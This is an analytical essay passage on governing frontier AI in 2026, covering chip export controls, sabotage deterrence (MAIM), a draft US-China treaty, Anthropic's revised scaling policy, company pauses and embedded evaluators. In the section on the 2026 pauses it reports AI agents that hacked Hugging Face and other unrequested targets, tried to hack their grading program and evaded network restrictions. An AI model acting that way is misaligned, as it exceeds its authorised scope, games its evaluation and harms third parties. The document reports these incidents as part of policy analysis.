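Buyers can also get around chip controls. The draft estimates that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would fill a very large data centre. Renting chips is easier than smuggling them, because for years American controls covered shipments but not remote use. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 interview, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was among the top customers of several American cloud companies. He added that Malaysia had built about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of this was for Chinese companies.

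The US Commerce Department tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers computing power rented through an intermediary. A data centre abroad can come under the rule without buying anything new if its customers change after the chips have arrived. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

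The American limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The draft treaty sets a far lower limit of 16 H100s for any group of chips outside monitored sites. It also bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which 750 H100s would reach in about two weeks at the speed the draft assumes, 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. The American rule could slow a rival's largest projects, but it could not enforce a training limit that strict. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

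The rule puts considerable pressure on third countries. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips, with exceptions for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list. The Commerce Department could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Malaysian data centre is not under American authority, but it has to vet its customers by American rules if it wants American chips. Depending on a supplier can make a country or company comply much as a binding order would, as long as there is no other supplier.

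China objected immediately. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two governments (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). China also controls important supplies. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, and it could also restrict rare earths again.

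The dispute did not cause a break in relations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a warm meeting between the two presidents on 19 November, at which, by the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI. Their officials were also preparing a first dialogue on AI safety, though The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests that the dispute might affect it. The US government was trying both to weaken China's AI industry and to discuss common dangers with China, and a few weeks of evidence can't show whether the two are compatible.

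Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributed the rule to a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's former head and a suspected Chinese spy. No AI agreement existed, so the rule could not have been a penalty for breaking one. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that Washington had suspended a different export control a year earlier, after trade talks with China. If China can lose access to chips because of a scandal and regain it by making trade concessions, the controls give it little reason to be careful with AI.

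To enforce an agreement by denying China chips, the United States would have to supply them while China complied and stop if it cheated. This would give China more to lose by cheating. But China would keep the chips it had already bought if the agreement collapsed, so the more it had bought, the faster its breakout would be and the less warning there would be.

### Sanctions and the loss of shared benefits

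Under the draft treaty, members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, except in emergencies. Such measures have a mixed record. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after years of UN sanctions, most of which then ended. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons.

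Sanctions usually take a long time to hurt, so they are badly suited to stopping a breakout that might take six months. A government that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage might also expect to force other countries to lift the sanctions. Sanctions are more useful against lesser breaches, such as refusing an inspection or leaving chips off a register. If a state repeatedly did these things, sanctions that took a year to have an effect could still change its behaviour before it was ready to break out.

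A state could lose the benefits of an agreement much faster. The draft mentions AI chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their approval, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's declared data centres. It also suggests putting important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. This resembles Schelling's view of nuclear deterrence as an exchange of hostages, except that the hostages would be data centres instead of cities.

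These arrangements could make a response take effect almost immediately, but only on chips that inspectors already know about. They would also let either government threaten, in a crisis over Taiwan, to switch off much of the other's AI industry, even if neither had broken the AI agreement. Both would therefore want to keep some chips without a switch, and a secret project would want the same chips.

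### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain a race even without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which any attacker can expect devastating retaliation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If a state races to build superintelligence and loses control of it, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have to fear for their survival.
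2. They can do something about it, because such a project depends on large data centres that are hard to hide or defend. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, use military force.
3. Every state knows this, so none expects to finish such a project, and none makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation between the major AI powers. They reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because states will break treaties that aren't backed by force. They also reject an American project to win the AI race outright, because China would have strong reason to attack it before it succeeded.

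The earlier condition for deterring a breakout applies here too, if p now stands for the chance that rivals stop the project. They have to notice it, decide to act and succeed. If each of these has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance is only 51 per cent. Deterring a state that expects victory to bring nine times as much benefit as being stopped would bring harm requires a 90 per cent chance overall, or about 97 per cent at each stage. The harm from being stopped may also be fairly small, since a country whose AI project fails can try again, whereas one that starts a nuclear war can lose its cities.

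The threat to stop a project is stronger when more rivals can carry it out. If two states each independently have a 51 per cent chance of stopping the project, the chance that at least one does is 76 per cent. In this unusual case, having many independent powers helps to prevent a race, contrary to Bostrom's general worry. But each additional power might also attack a harmless project by mistake.

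Critics doubt that the threat would work, partly because a state can't respond to something it has not seen. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the members of a treaty should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. That proposal assumed that others could recognise some level of progress and interrupt it in time. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is fairly easy, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. Such inspections would help, but they would also bring back most of a treaty's verification problems.

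A state also has to know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, while AI has no equally obvious one. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. A company could approach it gradually by handing over a quarter of its research, then half, then nearly all. Governments might spend months arguing about whether the company had gone too far. If the recursion made research ten times faster, as in one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, AI would progress as much during a three-month argument as it would have in two and a half years at the old rate.

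The paper proposes that rivals agree in advance on how they would respond to each kind of provocation, and that they distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. This might work for extreme cases, but rivals would find it harder to agree on a line that both could recognise while a project was still small enough to stop safely.

The threat could also lead to war. An attack on a data centre is an attack on the country that contains it, and that country may have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend relying on the less violent methods where possible and building data centres far from cities. But *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

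Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states could agree not to fortify their projects, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They also think fortification is impractical, because a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. This is a good answer about bunkers but a weaker one about computer security, because the paper also urges governments to protect AI models from theft by terrorists and criminals, and many of the same precautions would make a project harder for a rival government to disrupt.

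Finally, MAIM depends on AI projects being large and concentrated. If a dangerous system could be trained on only 1,000 chips, or across dozens of small sites, a rival would have no obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help once development is less centralised. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and see it as a way to gain time and give states a reason to accept verification.

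*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to critics by restating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. On this view, MAIM is partly a prediction, and Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* also presents it that way. If the prediction is right, the objections are mostly reasons to make the standoff safer, because governments will resort to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. But the prediction could easily be wrong, because leaders might not believe that superintelligence is close, or might fear a war more than a rival's AI. Their threats of sabotage won't deter rivals who don't expect them to follow through.

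### The 2025 draft agreement

The draft treaty, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the fullest published design for combining all these methods. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The 2025 text has fifteen articles, with explanations and historical precedents for each. Its authors present the numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise:

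| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a connected or co-located group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only at a declared and monitored site |
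| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Controlled or banned |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The main limit is deliberately low. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Smaller groups of chips could go unmonitored because sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The restrictions on research are meant to slow the fall in the computing power needed for a given capability, which by the draft's estimate drops by a factor of three each year.

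An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could add others later. A technical body would keep the registers, organise inspections and propose changes to the rules. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Every council decision would have to be unanimous, and either country could veto the technical body.

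The low training limit also gives members time to respond to a breach. An accused member would have up to five days to explain itself, and if the council then ordered an inspection, the member would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. By the draft's figures, a secret site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day, long before inspectors arrived. But if a dangerous system took 10²⁶ operations, the same site would need almost four months. The time available to respond therefore depends on the gap between the legal limit and the amount of training that is actually dangerous, and nobody knows how large that gap is.

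Under the rule of unanimity, either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own territory, so the council could not enforce the agreement against its two most important members. This power is close to the Soviet veto that Baruch wanted to remove in 1946. The draft therefore leaves enforcement to individual states. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort. Any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber operations to attacks on AI hardware, without the council's permission. Such actions are meant to be a last resort. They must be proportionate and publicly explained, and must end once the threat has gone. The council would review them afterwards.

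The draft treaty would work between Washington and Beijing much like MAIM with written rules. It would be better than the unwritten version because numerical limits are clearer red lines, and concentrating chips at declared sites would make a breach easier to see and stop.

The danger of escalation would remain. Members would promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression, but a government whose data centres had just been bombed might not keep that promise. The draft's precedents include the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These strikes, against countries without nuclear weapons, are evidence that strong states will use force to stop weaker ones from acquiring a dangerous technology. They are little evidence of how the United States and China would treat each other.

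### Countries that stay outside

A deal between the United States and China would not be enough. According to the draft, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. Almost every country with the necessary chips would therefore have to take part.

Countries that joined could buy AI chips and run them under supervision. Countries that refused could not buy chips or chip-making machines from members, though they might still rent monitored computing power. If they tried to build superintelligence, they would face the same Protective Actions as a member that cheated. The proposed justification is self-defence under the UN Charter, on the grounds that a disaster anywhere would threaten everyone. A country that thought the danger was exaggerated would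 see these actions as an illegal attack.

Leaving would be just as difficult. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would still face force if it later broke the limits. The draft acknowledges that these conditions go beyond the precedents it identifies. Ordinary members would also have little control over the rules, since the council could amend the treaty without their votes.

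The same treaty therefore belongs at different points on the four-step scale, depending on which country is considering it:

| Design | Who decides how to respond | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls by one state | The supplier's government | Not an agreement, though they could help to enforce one at the second step |
| Treaty sanctions | Each member, or the UN Security Council | Second step |
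| MAIM without formal terms | Each rival for itself | First step in form, but with force behind it |
| MAIM with agreed limits and inspections | Each rival for itself | Second step |
| MIRI draft, as it applies to the United States and China | Each of them, with a veto over the council | Second step |
| MIRI draft, as it applies to most other countries | The United States and China together, or any member that uses force | Close to the third step |

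For a country such as Malaysia or Brazil, the coalition would have most of the features of a global authority for AI. The country could not reject the rules and keep its own AI industry, or leave the agreement and start again. It could refuse to sign, but that would make little difference to whether it could build advanced AI.

The coalition would still be weaker than a global authority because it could not overrule its leaders and would probably collapse if they fell out. It might also be unable to coerce a nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia or India. The draft acknowledges that powerful states will join only if it suits their interests. Having two rivals in charge offers some protection against abuse, because each could block the other in the council. But they could also agree to grant themselves exceptions that they refused to everyone else, and smaller members could not outvote them.

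Enforcement, like inspection, depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous project needs. While a project needs 100,000 advanced chips, suppliers can refuse to sell that many. But if that number fell by a factor of three each year, a project would need only 1,000 chips after just over four years, and the coalition might then have to attack countries that refused to admit inspectors. Unless the ban on research slowed that decline, an agreement that began as little more than a suppliers' boycott would need powers close to those of a global authority within a few years.

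## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

Governments would need to use less coercion if the companies building advanced AI chose to hold back. Only a few companies work at the frontier, and any of them could slow down immediately without a treaty.

A company's public promise of restraint can help by informing rivals of its intentions. In the earlier assurance game, holding back is the better choice for a player who is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will do the same, so a promise that raised that confidence from 60 to 70 per cent would be enough. But rivals have to believe the promise, and a company that meant to race might promise restraint just to slow the others down. Giving up revenue or part of a lead is better evidence, since a company planning to race would be reluctant to give up either.

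A company can protect itself by promising to pause only if its rivals do. This condition becomes harder to meet as the field grows, because a single refusal releases all the others from their promises.

Good practices can also spread through competition. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that attract staff without burdening the company much, but a company that paused for a long time could lose the lead that made it attractive to recruits.

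The size of that lead largely determines how much a pause hurts a company's competitive position. A company three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead, but one that is level with a rival would fall six weeks behind. Companies therefore lose more by pausing when the race is close, and close races are the most dangerous in the 2013 model with public information.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

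In September 2023, Anthropic made one of the clearest promises of this kind, and it applied regardless of what competitors did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

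The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

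The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says plainly that it cannot commit to the second list alone. Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
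- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

For now, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. That threshold may not be far off. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the historical rate, mostly because of AI-assisted research, according to Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei*. (METR's baseline may differ from Anthropic's.)

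Neither promise covers the most worrying case, in which Anthropic has a highly capable model and a careless rival is close behind. This case could easily arise. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With a gap that small, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was about to catch up.

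If Anthropic went ahead largely because rivals were creating similar risks anyway, it would still have to publish a comparison with them and get its risk report approved by its board and a separate oversight trust. These procedural checks could embarrass the company or make it hesitate, but they don't require it to stop. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy with its board's approval. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions since February but keeps the appendix on competitors.

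Anthropic's argument is a reasonable objection to pausing alone for a long time, but a much less convincing one to a short pause by a company with a lead. The change also made the policy a weaker signal, because a rival can now release Anthropic from its first promise by catching up.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies nevertheless held back several times in 2026. Most of these decisions followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program grading its work.

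OpenAI gives the dates of its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Accounts differ on the cause of OpenAI's September pause. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed it to an agent that got around network restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), cited incidents from earlier in the summer. Reuters reported OpenAI's cancelled launch in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

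| Company and month | What it held back | Length | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | Followed the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises | Followed incidents in its own tests |
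| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards | Its agents' behaviour during training or over the summer |
| OpenAI, September | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment |

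No company cited an agreement with a rival in these cases. OpenAI reacted to its own incidents and test results, and Anthropic apparently did the same in August. OpenAI stopped work on its best models while competitors were close, so competition does not overwhelm all caution. But a company has selfish reasons to stop when its agents break into other people's computers. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A better test of restraint would be a danger that fell mostly on outsiders and had not yet embarrassed any company.

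Anthropic's November delay comes closer to meeting that test. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted it, and the company will extend it if security and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend) are not good enough by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams that advance the models to work such as alignment. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. If the company's account is accurate, it diverted real effort from advancing its models.

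Outsiders have little way to check Anthropic's claim that it delayed training a new model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough. The one piece of supporting evidence is that on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed the training by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay probably happened.

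The cost of the delay is less clear. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and two more models on 9 November, though it later held back the general release of some newer ones. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the November announcement. An index was adding the company that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the six-week delay, but they evidently didn't consider it a disaster.

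### Fourteen days or ninety

Along with the delay, Amodei announced a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. This leaves Anthropic to decide which research counts as safety work, and a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

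Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Claude would reach the level he fears in six more generations. If each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, six waits would add 84 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

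Amodei wants legislation to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Six such waits would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the range he hoped for. He calls the 14-day rule a first small step and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Still, Anthropic's own wait is shorter than the one he wants for everyone, which is roughly what the theory of racing predicts.

### Pledges between rivals

Joint restraint could close that gap. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei linked to it in September when he used the same phrase for his plan. The employees could pressure their managers but not bind them.

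Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. He compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

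Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but would not limit self-improvement, which takes place inside the companies.

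Meta's leaders were less enthusiastic. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He was defending each company's freedom to decide for itself. By November, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, was warning that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of unchecked self-improvement. Meta's leaders may therefore accept that much of the danger is real and still reject a common limit.

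The widest commitment came from a White House meeting on 29 September, where executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law.

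| Initiative | What it obliges | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing on the companies' part | Nobody | Nothing |
| Amodei's plan, September | Anthropic must admit embedded evaluators; the other two steps bind nobody yet | The evaluators | Bad publicity, if the evaluators can report it |
| Altman's pledge, September | OpenAI must do the same | The evaluators | Bad publicity, on the same condition |
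| White House accord, September | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside evaluator and a board committee | The company's own team and board, and the outside evaluator | No legal penalty |

None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord could make development safer at any given speed, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A company could therefore meet the accord's terms by using a lenient evaluator.

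### Competition law and the charge of a cartel

Even willing companies might find it hard to agree on a limit, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. If several companies jointly promised to delay their next models, customers could argue that they had conspired to restrict supply. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. A company can generally announce its own pause and hope that others follow, but without a negotiated deal it has no assurance that they will.

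The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues against loosening these restrictions. It says that the kind of regulation Amodei favors would burden new companies much more than large ones and would protect Anthropic from competition. This is a serious concern if the leading companies write the rules. It applies less to rules that cover only the few developers with the most capable models, since few newcomers would be subject to them.

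Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei's position is similar. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Amodei argued in September that regulation works best because it covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily.

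### Whether the companies admitted evaluators

The evaluator pledge is the easiest to check. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a standard. Under it, evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose how much access they had.

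Anthropic began to carry out its pledge within about a month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Accenture would therefore have a lot to lose by displeasing Anthropic, even if no payment depended on a particular finding.

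OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. According to ITPro, OpenAI offers them access to source code, training data, unfinished models and discussions with researchers, as each assessment requires.

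This access is considerable, but less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who have something to report. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

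Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes they do not meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. In his later essay, he writes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore also applies to companies, even when they invite inspectors voluntarily.

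METR's finding gave outsiders evidence of how fast Anthropic was progressing, which is what a pacing agreement would have to control. If evaluators at several companies published comparable figures, each company would have a better idea of whether its rivals were slowing down, but none of the pledges requires this.

### Pauses without a bargain

In 2026, two leading developers stopped valuable work for weeks at a time, and one gave up a planned launch, without an order from any authority. This is evidence that companies can pause despite competition, but it is much weaker evidence that they can end a race by themselves. If progress were twice as fast as the historical rate, a company that stopped completely for six weeks in a year would still make as much progress that year as it would in about 21 months at the historical rate.

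No one tested a conditional promise either. No company publicly said that it was pausing because a rival had paused, or resuming because a rival had refused to pause. Public pauses also cannot show how often a company saw a problem and carried on, or how much more careful it would have been without competitors. No company yet had good reason to think that one more training run would give it a decisive strategic advantage, which is when it would be most tempted to break a promise.

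A national law would remove one weakness of voluntary restraint, because a single American company could no longer release the others from restraint by refusing to slow down. But it would not bind developers in China, and Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. An American law that delayed development for much longer than that lead would therefore face the same objection Anthropic raised against pausing alone.

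## Talks and informal rules between governments

Restraining both American and Chinese AI developers would require the cooperation of both governments, which began to talk about AI in 2026. They planned regular discussions and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. These are confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that help rivals avoid misunderstandings without limiting what either can build. They belong to the first of the four steps between informal norms and world government. By early December 2026, the two governments had not agreed on anything stronger for AI.

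### How a hotline can prevent a war but not a race

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message from the Soviet leader. The next year, the two superpowers set up a hotline, a direct link for written messages between Washington and Moscow. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in 1967, for example, President Johnson told Moscow that planes leaving an American carrier were going to help the ship.

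In the earlier calculation about striking first, a state could have reason to strike once it thought an attack was more than 10 per cent likely. Suppose it mistakes a military exercise for preparations for war, and its estimate rises to 15 per cent. A message that lowers the estimate to 5 per cent could prevent a war without either side giving up any weapons.

American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other, and some had collided, before the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. They agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres, and stop aiming guns and missile launchers at each other in mock attacks. Officers from both navies then met every year to review complaints.

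Neither measure limited the size of anyone's forces. The superpowers' nuclear arsenals roughly doubled between 1963 and their peak in 1986, and the Soviet navy kept expanding after 1972.

An AI hotline could work perfectly while both countries developed AI at full speed. If the race is an assurance game, communication could slow it, but the two sides would have to tell each other how fast they were developing AI. The channel planned in 2026 is only for reporting incidents.

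Governments can also abandon such measures easily. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness. That same year, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. War on the Rocks suggests that departures from expected behaviour can at least provide early warning.

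### The record from 2024 to Shenzhen

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was probably an easy promise, since neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. The agreement covered only the use of nuclear weapons and did not limit how fast either country developed AI.

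President Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that they could talk because the United States was "in the lead". If the talks depend on an American lead, they could stop as China catches up, even though a close race can be especially dangerous.

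In New York on 20 September, Bessent made a more specific proposal to Chinese officials, under which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the discussion did not include chip export controls.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments described the results differently. The US government said they had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and to create a channel for communicating about incidents. (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The Chinese government said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", should work together to prevent its misuse, and must keep it under human control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set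 up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

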